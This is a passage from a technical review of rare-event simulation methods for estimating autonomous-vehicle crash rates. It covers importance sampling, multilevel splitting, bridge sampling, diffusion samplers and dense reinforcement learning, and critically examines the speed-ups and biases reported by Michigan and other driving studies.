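O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used the cross-entropy method to test complete driving systems, including one that steered from camera images. They built their exposure model from a public dataset of traffic videos recorded on Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. They trained several neural networks to imitate the recorded drivers, rewarding each one when a second network classified its driving as human. They then fitted a normal distribution to the 404 numbers in their last layers, so that each draw gives a slightly different human-like driver.

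Each simulation placed the tested vehicle among five others on about 2 kilometres of the highway. The random quantities were the drivers' 404 numbers plus each vehicle's starting position, angle and speed. The researchers estimated how often the shortest time to collision during a run fell below a threshold, rather than how often crashes occurred.

Three estimates are available for a vehicle that drove by laser scanner, with a threshold of 0.14 seconds. Plain sampling gave 12.4 dangerous events per million runs (standard error 3.1) with 1.3 million runs, and 20 per million (standard error 14.1) with 100,000 runs. The cross-entropy method gave 19.8 per million (standard error 8.9) with 100,000 fresh draws. At a threshold of 0.19 seconds, the cross-entropy method gave 1,080 per million, while the 1.3 million plain runs gave 1,330. That gap is about 2.5 standard errors, which is hard to attribute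 to the sampling error reported for the cross-entropy method.

The count of 100,000 draws also excludes the search, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. If the researchers had spent all 600,000 runs on plain sampling, the standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 5, compared with 8.9. For the camera-based vehicle, they reused the settings and searched with only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs. At the strictest threshold they report for that vehicle, 50,000 draws gave a standard error of 18 per million, compared with 46 for the same number of plain runs. At the mildest threshold, plain sampling did slightly better.

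O'Kelly and colleagues report finding 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. They also report a speed of 10 to 300 times that of real-world testing for each processor, because the simulator runs up to 30 times faster than real time. The gain is far smaller than in the braking example, probably mostly because there are more random quantities. With hundreds of them the weights become unstable, so the researchers let the mean of each of the 404 driver numbers move by no more than 0.01. Under the resulting $q$, other cars mostly boxed in the tested vehicle, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster.

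They had another reason to draw new tests. From the 100 rounds, they kept the distribution whose worst tests were most dangerous, and those results were partly due to chance. Including that round's tests would have made the estimated rate too high.

### Multilevel splitting

A tester who can't find a good family can avoid writing down $q$ at all. Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones:

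$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{level }1)\times P(\text{level }2 \mid \text{level }1)\times \dots \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{last level})$$

Suppose she runs 1,000 encounters from natural traffic, and in 30 of them the cars come within 5 metres of each other. She discards the other 970 and copies the 30 until she has 1,000 again. The copies are identical, so she changes each one by a random walk. At each step the walk proposes a small change to the encounter, always rejects it if the cars no longer come within 5 metres, and otherwise accepts or rejects it so that natural proportions hold among the encounters that remain. In 30 of the new 1,000, the cars come within 1 metre. She copies and changes those in the same way, and 35 of the last 1,000 end in a crash. The estimate is

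$$0.03 \times 0.03 \times 0.035 = 0.0000315,$$

or about 32 crashes per million encounters. Each crash in the last batch counts as 0.0009 of a crash, which is the share of natural encounters that would have survived both cuts.

If the runs at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 30% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 340,000 runs to reach that error, while splitting takes 21,000 with ten steps in each random walk. In practice the copies stay similar to one another, so the error is larger than calculated. In the version Corso and colleagues describe, the algorithm sets the levels itself by always keeping a fixed share of the runs.

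The random walk is the weak point of splitting. If crashes lie in two separate regions and all the surviving copies are in one, small changes may never reach the other. The walk can also get stuck in a region with an awkward shape. Sinha and colleagues tested splitting on a controller for a small simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. The controller fails in about 16 of every million runs, and the starting conditions that lead to failure form an extremely irregular set. Splitting estimated the failure rate less accurately than plain sampling with the same number of runs.

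### Bridges between natural traffic and failure

Splitting discards a run that misses the level by a centimetre and keeps one that just reaches it. Sinha and colleagues replace these hard cuts with a gradual tilt. Let $f(x)$ be the safety score of a run and $\gamma$ the score at which it counts as a failure. Each rung of their ladder from natural traffic to failure has the density, up to a constant,

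$$\rho_k(x) = p(x)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta_k \max(0,\ f(x)-\gamma)\big).$$

If $f$ is a distance in metres and $\beta_k$ is 2, failures keep their full natural density, a run that stays 1 metre away from failure keeps 14% of its density, and a run that stays 3 metres away keeps 0.25%. The first distribution, with $\beta_0 = 0$, is natural traffic, and the distribution concentrates on failures as $\beta_k$ grows.

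Let $Z_k$ be the sum of $\rho_k$ over all situations, so that $Z_0 = 1$. The natural rate is then the product of the ratios $Z_k/Z_{k-1}$, multiplied by the share of runs on the last rung that fail. Bridge sampling estimates each ratio from runs on both of the neighbouring rungs:

$$\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}} = \frac{E_{k-1}\!\left[\sqrt{\rho_k(x)/\rho_{k-1}(x)}\right]}{E_k\!\left[\sqrt{\rho_{k-1}(x)/\rho_k(x)}\right]}$$

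The subscripts on $E$ show which rung supplies the runs. The estimate is accurate if the two rungs overlap, meaning that many runs from one would be unremarkable on the other. The researchers increase the overlap with normalising flows, which are neural networks that learn a reversible map from a complicated distribution to a plain bell curve. The map leaves the ratios unchanged. Their random walk follows the direction of danger, but its moves preserve volume, so it avoids the correction that ruins the simple nudging method.

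They gave each method the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows the mean squared error relative to the true rate. An error of 0.01 means a typical estimate is off by about 10%, and an error of 1 means it is off by about 100%.

| Simulated system | Failures per million | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
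|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing car | 16 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Rocket landing in gusts of wind | 23 | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Racing program A | about 25 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.23 |
| Racing program B | about 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

The two racing programs have almost the same average score, 903 and 899 points, but program A has a disastrous run more than twice as often. Neural bridge sampling could detect this difference and plain sampling couldn't, though the neural bridge estimate for program A was still off by nearly 50% in a typical trial. In a simple two-dimensional problem, plain sampling was more efficient for probabilities above about 1 in 1,000 because it doesn't need to build a series of intermediate distributions. The researchers took $p$ as given in all of these experiments, and none of them used recorded traffic.

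### Models of the failure boundary

Simulating a full driving system can take a minute, while a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the simulation's outcome, takes almost no time. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that runs some tests, fits a surrogate to predict where the system fails and how certain that prediction is, uses the surrogate to choose the next tests, and fits it again. The method uses the surrogate both to search for failures and to estimate how probable a failure is.

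A tester can use a surrogate to estimate a rate in two ways. She can draw millions of situations from $p$ and count how many the surrogate predicts will crash, but any error in the predicted boundary then biases the rate. In the braking example, a surrogate that put the boundary at 3.8 instead of 4 would give 72 crashes per million instead of 32. Alternatively, she can use the surrogate only to choose $q$, and run the real software on the tests she draws. If she centred $q$ on 3.8, the estimate would stay unbiased and she would need only about 6% more tests than with the cross-entropy distribution.

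Surrogates can also predict a probability of failure, which suits a system that doesn't always behave the same way in the same situation. Corso and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Uesato and others that the best proposal $q$ is then proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{P(\text{failure} \mid x)}$. If two situations are equally common and the system fails in one of them 1 time in 100 and in the other 1 time in 10,000, the tester should draw the riskier one only ten times as often, even though the system fails there a hundred times as often. Uesato's group trained their failure predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the system, which fail more often but in related ways.

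### Sampling from the distribution of failures

Many recent methods aim for the ideal proposal, which is natural traffic restricted to failures. Delecki and colleagues do this with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. They draw disturbances from $p$, score each simulated run by how close it came to failure, and train the network to produce disturbances for a requested score. Then they request scores closer to failure, simulate the results, keep those that score below a stricter threshold, and train again. They tested the method on five problems, the largest with 1,200 random quantities, and it recovered failure modes that other methods missed.

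Samples of this kind show how failures divide among modes, for instance that 70% are rear-end collisions, but the failure rate $r$ can't be estimated from the samples alone. Every failure has density $q^*(x) = p(x)/r$, so a tester who could compute $q^*(x)$ at just one failure could divide $p(x)$ by it to get $r$. Delecki and colleagues mention that diffusion models may be able to compute such densities, but they found the failure rates of their test problems by plain sampling. For a simulated lunar lander, that took 2 billion runs and 520 days of simulation time.

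Warner and colleagues used the same diffusion method on their truck. Nine of 300 runs crashed, and in four of those crashes the truck would have needed to brake harder than it could. The crashes were far more probable under the noise model than those from adaptive stress testing, but the rate of nine in 300 is again a property of the sampler. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) judges its samplers by density (how realistic the generated failures are) and coverage (how much of the variety of true failures they include). A sampler can score well on both even if $r$ is unknown.

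Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, come closer to a method with usable weights. They multiply a diffusion model's density by $e^{\beta S(x)}$, where $S$ is a learned score that is higher for runs that look more like failures, and prove that the result is an exact form of importance sampling. They note that the diffusion model's distribution needn't match the real system, which is fine for finding failures, their main purpose. But weights computed against that distribution would give the failure rate under the diffusion model, so a tester who wants the rate on real roads has to put the density fitted to recorded traffic in the numerator of the weights.

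### Turning a plain search into a proposal

Crashes from an ordinary falsifier are still useful because they show where to test. The tester groups them into clusters and places a distribution with a known formula, such as a bell curve, around each cluster. She adds a share of natural traffic to make a defensive mixture, and fixes that mixture before running any more tests. Then she draws new tests from it and computes the weighted estimate. Wide bell curves are safer, because crashes just outside curves that are too narrow get weights near the maximum.

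Only the part of the mixture that follows the natural distribution protects against failure modes the search missed, so it helps to restart the search many times before building the mixture.

A search that chooses disturbances step by step, like adaptive stress testing, gives the tester more to work with. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a NASA poster, first train a program to cause failures, then build a random environment $q$ from what it learned, and finally draw runs from $q$ and weight them by $p/q$. Corso and colleagues give the ideal version of such an environment, which draws each disturbance $x$ in state $s$ with probability

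$$q(x \mid s) = p(x \mid s)\times\frac{F(s')}{F(s)},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows and $F$ is the chance of an eventual failure from a given state. Suppose the driver ahead brakes hard once in 1,000 moments like this one, and a crash then follows 10% of the time, against 0.01% otherwise. Hard braking contributes 0.0001 to a total crash probability of 0.0002, so the environment should make the driver brake hard half of the time. The step then has a weight of 0.002.

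In both cases the tester leaves the original search runs out of the estimate. She doesn't know how likely the search was to produce them, and she built $q$ around the crashes it found, so those crashes are certain to lie where $q$ is large. In the earlier example of dangerous cut-ins, 1,665 tests contained 42 crashes and gave an estimate of 5 crashes per million encounters. If she added 40 crashes from her search as though she had drawn them from $q$, she would have 82 crashes in 1,705 tests and an estimate of 9.6 per million, nearly double the true rate.

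## What did the driving studies measure?

The driving studies estimated how often simulated vehicles crash in traffic modelled on recorded driving, and counted how many fewer tests importance sampling required. Most come from the University of Michigan, where engineers started with a single lane change and worked up to a network of streets. Zhao and colleagues call the method accelerated evaluation. It has four steps: fit a model of other drivers' behaviour to recorded traffic, change it so that those drivers take more risks, run the automated vehicle among them, and weight the results to estimate the rate in normal traffic.

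### One car changes lanes

For lane changes, Zhao and colleagues took 403,581 recorded cases from the Safety Pilot programme and kept the roughly 174,000 in which the gap to the car behind was closing. They described each case by the speed of the car that changes lanes, the gap, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it shrinks. They fitted distributions to the reciprocals of the gap and the time to collision, because this puts the dangerous cases in the tail of each distribution. The reciprocal of the gap followed a Pareto distribution, and the reciprocal of the time to collision roughly followed an exponential one with an average that depends on speed. After the lane change, the simulated driver holds a constant speed.

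The tested vehicle, also simulated, had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set time gap to the car ahead, and an emergency brake modelled on that of a 2011 Volvo V60. The researchers estimated the rates of crashes, injuries and conflicts. A conflict happens when the tested vehicle enters a zone around the other car that extends 30 feet behind that car's rear bumper. To estimate injuries, they gave each crash a probability of moderate or worse injury that rises with impact speed. They then averaged the weighted probabilities, instead of weighted ones and zeros for whether an injury occurred.

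They used the cross-entropy method to choose the skewed distributions. For conflicts, it mostly shortened the gaps. For crashes, it barely changed the gaps and instead shortened the time to collision, because the emergency brake triggers on time to collision. The table shows the distance needed to estimate each rate to within 20% at 80% confidence.

| Event | Miles with plain sampling | Miles with importance sampling | Ratio |
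|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

Most of the ratio for conflicts comes from how the researchers count miles, not from importance sampling. The recorded cars drove 7.64 miles for every closing lane change. The researchers count all of those miles for plain sampling, but only the few seconds of the lane change itself for the accelerated tests. Plain sampling needed 5,900 lane changes, about 16 times as many as the 364 that importance sampling needed. The search for the skewed distributions also took 100 lane changes per round, and the researchers used the settings from the tenth round. With those roughly 1,000 search runs included, plain sampling needed only about four times as many.

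Crashes are rarer, so importance sampling can save more simulation. The 47.1 million miles contain about 6.2 million closing lane changes, and plain sampling reaches this precision after about 41 crashes. The simulated vehicle crashes about once in 150,000 such lane changes, or once per 1.1 million miles. A search that uses 500 lane changes per round adds few compared with 6.2 million.

The choice of curves matters most in the tail. For crashes, the search left the skewed gap distribution close to the exponential curve it started from. An exponential tail thins out faster than the Pareto tail fitted to traffic, so extremely short gaps can be rarer in the tests than in the exposure model, and a crash at such a gap would have a large weight. A single curve also has to fit both the everyday gaps, which make up nearly all the data, and the dangerous ones, where the crashes occur. A later refinement,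 also fitted to more than 400,000 Safety Pilot lane changes, replaced each single curve with a piecewise mixture, which uses separate curves for different ranges of a variable. In simulation, it was more accurate and more efficient than the single curves.

### Following another car

Unlike a lane change, following another car requires a driver to respond to it for a minute or more. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.3 million recorded miles and found 163,332 stretches of more than 50 seconds in which one car followed another and neither changed lanes. They fitted a simple rule for how the driver in front accelerates. Every 0.3 seconds, the next acceleration is about 85% of the current one, plus a small correction for speed and a random term with a standard deviation of 0.39 metres per second squared. A run contains up to 119 of these random terms.

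As a baseline, the researchers drew the random terms from a wide uniform distribution, which made the driver in front accelerate and brake more sharply. After a million runs, the estimated crash rate had hardly begun to settle. The sharp movements mostly cancelled out, so the vehicle behind had little trouble following. Multiplying weights over up to 119 steps would have added to the noise.

A crash takes a coordinated series of movements. For each moment at which a crash could happen, the researchers calculated the most probable sequence of random terms that would cause one by then. Because the model of the tested vehicle was linear, this was a standard optimisation problem that a computer could solve before testing began. In each run, the simulator picks one of these moments at random and adds the matching sequence to the averages of the random terms. The driver in front still behaves randomly,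 but his movements vary around a plan that leads to a crash. As with other mixtures, each run's weight is its natural probability divided by its average probability across all the plans.

In a typical crash, the driver in front speeds up and opens a gap. The automated vehicle accelerates to close it, and the driver in front brakes hard just as the vehicle overshoots. Zhao and colleagues point out that the standard European and ISO tests of the time didn't include this manoeuvre.

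For the same precision as before, plain sampling would take 430 million runs to estimate the crash rate, and the skewed version took 3,840. For conflicts, plain sampling would take 1.07 million runs and the skewed version took 3,260. Plain sampling needs about 400 times as many runs for crashes as for conflicts, but the skewed version needs only 18% more. The speed-up is therefore about 100,000 for crashes and 300 for conflicts mostly because crashes are rarer, and the same method would have a bigger speed-up on a safer vehicle.

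Computing the weights requires no knowledge of the tested vehicle, but the researchers used its controller's equations to plan the crashes. A tester has those equations for a simple cruise control, but not for driving software built on neural networks.

### Every driver on a highway

Feng and colleagues addressed both limits, the single manoeuvre and the need for the vehicle's equations, in their 2021 highway study. They first built a naturalistic driving environment, a traffic simulation in which drivers' actions occur as often as they do in recorded traffic. They combined the Safety Pilot data with recordings from a second Michigan programme, in which 108 people drove 16 Honda Accords. They kept only highway driving in daylight on dry roads at 20 to 40 metres per second, which left 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes.

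The researchers sorted these records into six situations, such as driving freely, following a car, or changing lanes with one other car nearby. For each combination of speeds and distances, they counted how often drivers chose each of 33 manoeuvres: a left lane change, a right lane change, or one of 31 rates of acceleration and braking. In the simulation, each driver picked a manoeuvre at random according to these frequencies once a second, independently of the other drivers. After about 20,000 simulated kilometres, the distributions of speeds and gaps closely matched the recorded ones. Standard driver models from traffic engineering gave distributions that looked unnatural by comparison.

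To make crashes common, the program scores each possible manoeuvre of each nearby driver once a second. The score, called criticality, is the manoeuvre's natural probability multiplied by the chance that it leads to a crash. Suppose a driver in the next lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in during this second, and a cut-in leads to a crash 2% of the time. The car ahead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of braking hard, which leads to a crash 1 time in 100,000. The cut-in has a criticality of 2 in a million and the braking 1 in 100 million, so the program changes the probabilities only for the driver in the next lane. If half of that driver's choices still follow natural frequencies and cutting in is the only dangerous manoeuvre available, the driver now cuts in about half the time, and a cut-in gives the run a weight of 0.0002.

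The chance that a crash follows depends on the tested vehicle, which the researchers treated as a black box and represented with standard models of car-following and lane-changing. A reinforcement learning program computed the crash chances for car-following in about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, and the researchers combined these chances to approximate more complicated situations.

They tested two simulated vehicles in 400-metre runs. The first used the same kind of driver models as the surrogate, and the second had learned to drive by reinforcement learning. In natural traffic, the first averaged about 513,000 miles between crashes and the second 1.54 million, compared with 479,000 for human drivers on American highways. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% by plain sampling took 43.9 million tests for the first vehicle and 141 million for the second. In the adversarial traffic,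 it took 87,400 and 23,200 tests, about 500 and 6,000 times fewer.

These plain runs served as the benchmark, but at the reported distances between crashes they contain only about 21 and 23 crashes, so each has a standard error of about 20%. The speed-up also varies. When the researchers repeated the adversarial test ten times, the second vehicle needed between 2,300 and 9,400 tests on average, depending on the share of natural manoeuvres, instead of 23,200. With half of the manoeuvres natural, the estimates took 3 minutes and 11 seconds on 500 processor cores, while plain sampling took 19 and 65 hours.

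Comparing crash rates by type is a stricter check than comparing total rates, because errors for different types can cancel out in the total. The second vehicle crashed in 4.6% of the adversarial tests, and the researchers sorted those crashes into five types, such as rear-end collisions and sideswipes. After weighting, the rate of each type matched its rate in natural traffic to within the precision of the study.

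The adversarial traffic also produced crashes that engineers could learn from. In one, the vehicle steered left to avoid a car that was cutting in, but the other car abandoned the cut-in and moved back to the left at the same time. In 2,000 kilometres of natural traffic, neither vehicle had crashed or even met a close cut-in.

The program leaves a driver's actions at their natural frequencies whenever the surrogate would be safe. If the tested vehicle would crash in such a situation, that crash stays as rare in testing as it is in natural traffic. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) show in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that this can make the estimated crash rate too low. They use several surrogates together and adjust the share of each as test results come in. In simulated overtaking manoeuvres, their method needed fewer tests than either natural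 traffic or the 2021 method.

### Learning from the dangerous moments

In the 2021 study, a fixed formula set how often a driver attacked. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained neural networks to do this instead in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Almost everything in natural traffic is irrelevant to a crash, which is why the 2021 method altered so few manoeuvres. This makes training difficult, because ordinary reinforcement learning spreads the credit or blame for a crash over every step of a run, and the useful signal is lost in noise.

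The *Nature* study removes the steps in which there is no threat of a crash and joins the remaining ones, which is why the researchers call the method dense. Michigan Engineering (2023) describes this as removing the long stretches in which other road users behave as expected. Removing these steps doesn't distort the weights, because the simulated drivers behave naturally in them. Yang and colleagues use a simpler version with a table instead of a neural network. It starts each training run in a critical state and updates its estimates only in critical states.

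Next, the network needs a reward. The aim is a precise estimate, so the reward comes from the variance of the weighted estimate. In the formula for that variance, the natural rate $r$ is fixed, and only one term depends on the proposal $q$:

$$E_q\!\left[I(x)\,w_q(x)^2\right], \qquad w_q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

An obvious reward for a run is therefore $-I(x)\,w_q(x)^2$. This is 0 for a run without a crash, slightly negative for a crash with a small weight, and very negative for a crash with a large weight.

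This reward fails if the network learns on-policy, meaning only from runs that its current proposal generates. In the earlier example, the natural rate is 5 crashes per million encounters. A good proposal produces a crash in 2.5% of runs, each with a weight of 0.0002, so its average penalty is one billionth. A terrible proposal produces one crash per million runs, with a weight of 5, so its average penalty is 25,000 times larger. But in a batch of 10,000 training runs, the terrible proposal has a 99% chance of producing no crash. It then scores a perfect 0 and appears better than the good one. Training drifts towards traffic that avoids crashes, and tests in that traffic usually underestimate the crash rate. The on-policy version in the *Nature* study underestimated the crash rate for this reason.

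The remedy is to learn off-policy, from runs drawn from a different distribution $b$ that keeps crashes common throughout training. The same variance term can be written as an average over those runs:

$$E_q\!\left[I(x)\,w_q(x)^2\right] = E_b\!\left[I(x)\,w_b(x)\,w_q(x)\right], \qquad w_b(x) = \frac{p(x)}{b(x)}$$

Suppose $b$ is the good proposal from the example. When the terrible proposal is scored on a crash that $b$ produced, $w_b$ is 0.0002 and $w_q$ is 5, so the penalty is 0.001. Crashes make up 2.5% of the training runs, so the average penalty is 0.000025, which is the correct value. The penalty now appears in every batch, and the network can't improve its score by avoiding crashes.

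In the highway simulation, the vehicle crashed in 0.000000158 of the 400-metre tests in natural traffic, or about once per 1.6 million miles. In the trained environment it crashed in 0.00321 of the tests, about 20,000 times as often. If both environments give the same rate after weighting, the average weight of a crash in the trained environment must be $0.000000158 / 0.00321$, or about 0.00005.

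Reaching the same precision took 190 million tests in natural traffic and 91,000 in the trained environment, a speed-up of about 2,100. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained environment, but their uneven weights made the speed-up much smaller. The natural tests contained about 30 crashes and the trained environment about 290, so 290 weighted crashes gave only as much precision as 30 equally weighted ones. If every crash had had the average weight, about 9,300 tests would have been enough.

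The researchers also drove a real automated vehicle on a highway test track and an urban one. The tracks were empty, and the vehicle's software responded to simulated cars, a method called augmented reality. Across their experiments, the trained environments made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

### A complete driving system at Mcity

Liu and colleagues in the Michigan group then tested Autoware.Universe, a complete open-source system meant to drive without a human. They ran it at Mcity, the university's test site, and in a detailed simulation of the site. Mcity has six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The researchers fed the positions of other road users directly to the software, so the test left out any mistakes in recognising objects.

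Standard driver models never crash, so the researchers gave each simulated human driver some probability of temporarily overlooking other vehicles, traffic lights or signs. They calibrated these probabilities to five years of Michigan crash records. The simulated drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. Because the researchers tuned the model to those records, the match is not independent evidence that the simulated traffic is realistic.

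To make crashes common, the researchers multiplied the probability of each predicted collision by 3,000, up to a limit of 10% at intersections and 1% elsewhere. Fewer than 10% of real crashes happen at roundabouts, and the researchers found that if they skewed collision probabilities equally at every location, the estimate of the overall crash rate would converge slowly.

Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of the route, which took 936 hours on cloud servers. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The estimate leaves out laps in which the vehicle got stuck in one roundabout because of a software error, which the developers have since fixed. Liu and colleagues warn that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's.

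Estimating the crash rate of a vehicle this unsafe hardly requires importance sampling. At one crash per 330 miles, about 14,000 miles of simulated natural traffic would give the rate to within 30% at 95% confidence. The same precision for a vehicle as safe as a human driver would take about 14 million miles.

Autoware also took the exam-like part of the assessment, which uses fixed scenarios, and passed 6 of 14. The study's introduction gives eight passes, which is actually the number of failures, but the abstract and the detailed results both give six. Autoware stopped for pedestrians at a crosswalk in all 50 cases, but when they crossed elsewhere it avoided a collision in only 7 of 33. In one of those failures, the pedestrian was nearly 15 metres away when the test began, which the researchers rated as low risk, but the software braked too late and too weakly. It also collided in all 51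 cases in which an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane.

The researchers tested two real cars on a track to show that the tests can be run there. A Tesla Model 3 running the company's driver-assistance software faced a dummy car and a dummy child, each mounted on a low robotic platform that a car can drive over. It passed all ten cases, but ten passes would be unsurprising even for a car that failed a fifth of such cases. A Lincoln running Autoware drove among simulated cars in augmented reality and had crashes similar to those in the simulation. Neither car drove enough to estimate a crash rate.

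### A fixed set of 118 cases

A regulator might want every company to run the same short list of test cases, rather than a simulation that generates new traffic for each vehicle. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose such a list and calculate a crash rate from it. The data come from a national American study that recorded 33 million miles of everyday driving. The researchers drew about 300,000 random segments covering 31,000 miles, according to Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles*.

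After filtering, the researchers had 55,920 segments of normal driving and 90 crashes, each 15 seconds long and described by 48 measurements, such as the lowest speed and the smallest distance to another vehicle. They left out crashes that involved only one vehicle. From this pool they selected 118 cases that differ from one another as much as possible. Most of the selected cases are unusual, with 77 of the 118 lying farther from the centre of the pool than 99% of all segments.

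The researchers correct for this by giving each case a weight. These weights serve the same purpose as importance weights, but the researchers don't calculate them as $p/q$. They fit them so that the weighted set of 118 cases resembles the whole pool as closely as possible. The usual proof that a weighted estimate is unbiased therefore doesn't apply, and the accuracy depends on how well 118 weighted cases can stand in for the pool. With $\lambda_j$ as the weight of case $j$, $D_j$ as its distance, and $I_j$ equal to 1 if the vehicle crashes, the estimated crash rate is

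$$\Gamma_1\Gamma_2\,\frac{\sum_j \lambda_j I_j}{\sum_j \lambda_j D_j}.$$

The pool contains every eligible crash from 33 million miles but only a small sample of normal driving, and the factor $\Gamma_1$ corrects for this imbalance. The factor $\Gamma_2$ corrects for the segments that the filters removed. The researchers divide the result by the human crash rate in the same data, 90 crashes in 33 million miles, and call this ratio the scaling risk. A scaling risk of 2 means twice as many crashes per mile as human drivers have.

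As a check, Qian and colleagues scored the recorded human drivers on the 118 cases, which should give a scaling risk of 1. They got 1.176, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.441 to 3.138. The interval contains 1, but it would still do so if the estimate and both ends of the interval were doubled or halved.

They worked out the result for a hypothetical vehicle that fails 5 of the 118 cases, rather than testing an automated vehicle. The scaling risk is about 0.0001 if the five cases have tiny weights, and about 14 (with an interval from 6.5 to 29.5) if they are common ones. So two vehicles with the same number of failures can differ in estimated risk by a factor of more than 100,000.

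The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the weights. Three of the five common cases have weights above 0.02. If the weights add up to 1, each of these cases represents at least 2% of the pool, which is nearly all ordinary driving. A vehicle that crashed in 2% of ordinary 15-second segments would crash about every 12 minutes, but a scaling risk of 14 means about one crash every 26,000 miles. The mismatch probably arises because $\Gamma_1$ multiplies the whole sum. It correctly reduces the contribution of failures in the recorded crashes, which are overrepresented in the pool, but it also reduces the contribution of failures in ordinary driving, which is not. The formula may therefore greatly understate the risk of a vehicle that fails where humans had no difficulty, though it may work for one that fails where humans crashed.

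## When is a reweighted crash rate precise but wrong?

The driving studies call their estimates unbiased, meaning only that they equal, on average, the rate that plain sampling would give in the same simulator with the same exposure model. Zhao and colleagues called their car-following method unbiased because its crash rates converged to those from naturalistic driving tests, but those tests were also simulated. Their lane-change study likewise measured speed-ups against "naturalistic driving tests in simulation". Agreement with simulated tests shows that the weights are right, but not how closely the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

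A confidence interval narrows as the tester adds tests, even if the tests miss a kind of crash or her traffic model is wrong, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the estimated crash rate is correct.

### A kind of crash the tests almost never meet

In the cut-in example, 1,665 tests, half of them dangerous cut-ins, gave an estimated rate of 5 crashes per million encounters, to within 30%. Suppose the vehicle also crashes every time it meets a van stopped just past a bend, which happens in 2 of every 100,000 encounters. The tester doesn't know this and counts these encounters as safe. The van encounters add 20 crashes per million, so the true rate is 25.

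Only half of her tests are ordinary encounters, so each test has a 1 in 100,000 chance of meeting the van. The chance that any of the 1,665 tests does so is about 1.7%. If 1,000 testers each followed this plan, about 983 of them would report roughly 5 crashes per million, with an interval from about 3.5 to 6.5. The other 17 would meet the van once. That crash has a weight of 2, so they would report about 1,200 per million. The estimate is unbiased, so the average of all 1,000 reports would be close to 25 per million, but no tester would report a number near it.

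More tests would eventually fix this. With the same plan, the tester would need about 2.7 million tests to get within 30% of the true rate, more than the 1.7 million plain sampling would need. But she calculates the required number from the crashes she has seen, and gets 1,665.

Her roughly 832 ordinary encounters all ended without a crash. By the rule of three, this shows only that fewer than about 3,600 per million would end in one. The interval from 3.5 to 6.5 therefore depends almost entirely on her belief that ordinary encounters are safe. To show by testing alone that fewer than 25 per million end in a crash, she would have to run 120,000 of them without a crash.

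Yang and colleagues produced this error in simulated overtaking by building the adversarial traffic around a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the tested vehicle. The estimated crash rate did not converge to the rate in natural traffic. When they averaged three surrogates with normal, aggressive and conservative driving styles, the estimates converged for all three vehicles they tested.

The researchers could see the error because they also had the natural rate, which took about 123 million tests to estimate for that vehicle. A tester who uses importance sampling to avoid those tests has no natural rate to compare her estimate with. The repair also requires that the situations dangerous for the surrogates include all those dangerous for the tested vehicle, which she can't check without knowing where that vehicle fails.

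### An upper bound with a guarantee

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses why this kind of error goes unnoticed. Suppose the vehicle in the earlier braking example, which crashes if a number exceeds 4, also crashes if the number is below −3. That adds 1,350 crashes per million to the original 32, but a proposal centred on 4 would produce a number below −3 about once in 800 billion tests. The estimate therefore stays at 32, more than 40 times too low. Arief and colleagues prove that in cases like this the estimate is very likely to settle on the rate of the known failures, and that the measured noise will look acceptable even though the true variance is enormous.

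They also tested search methods on a two-dimensional problem with two separate groups of failures. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one group, and its estimate was about 50% too low even though its apparent relative error was mostly under 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method did well with two bell curves, but a tester usually doesn't know how many she needs.

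Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on the crash rate instead of the exact rate. The bound is guaranteed, apart from a small sampling error, under a condition they call orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a situation causes a crash, every more extreme situation does too. For example, if the vehicle avoids a crash when a car cuts in 20 metres ahead and the gap closes at 8 metres per second, it must also avoid one at any longer gap that closes more slowly, so one safe test proves that all these milder situations are safe.

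In the method's first stage, any search procedure supplies a mixture of crashes and safe runs. The rectangles from the safe runs cover an area that is certainly safe, and the tester treats everything outside it as a possible crash. In the second stage, she finds the most likely situation in each part of the possible crash area, puts a bell curve on each one, and uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of the whole area. This probability is an upper bound on the crash rate because the area includes every real crash.

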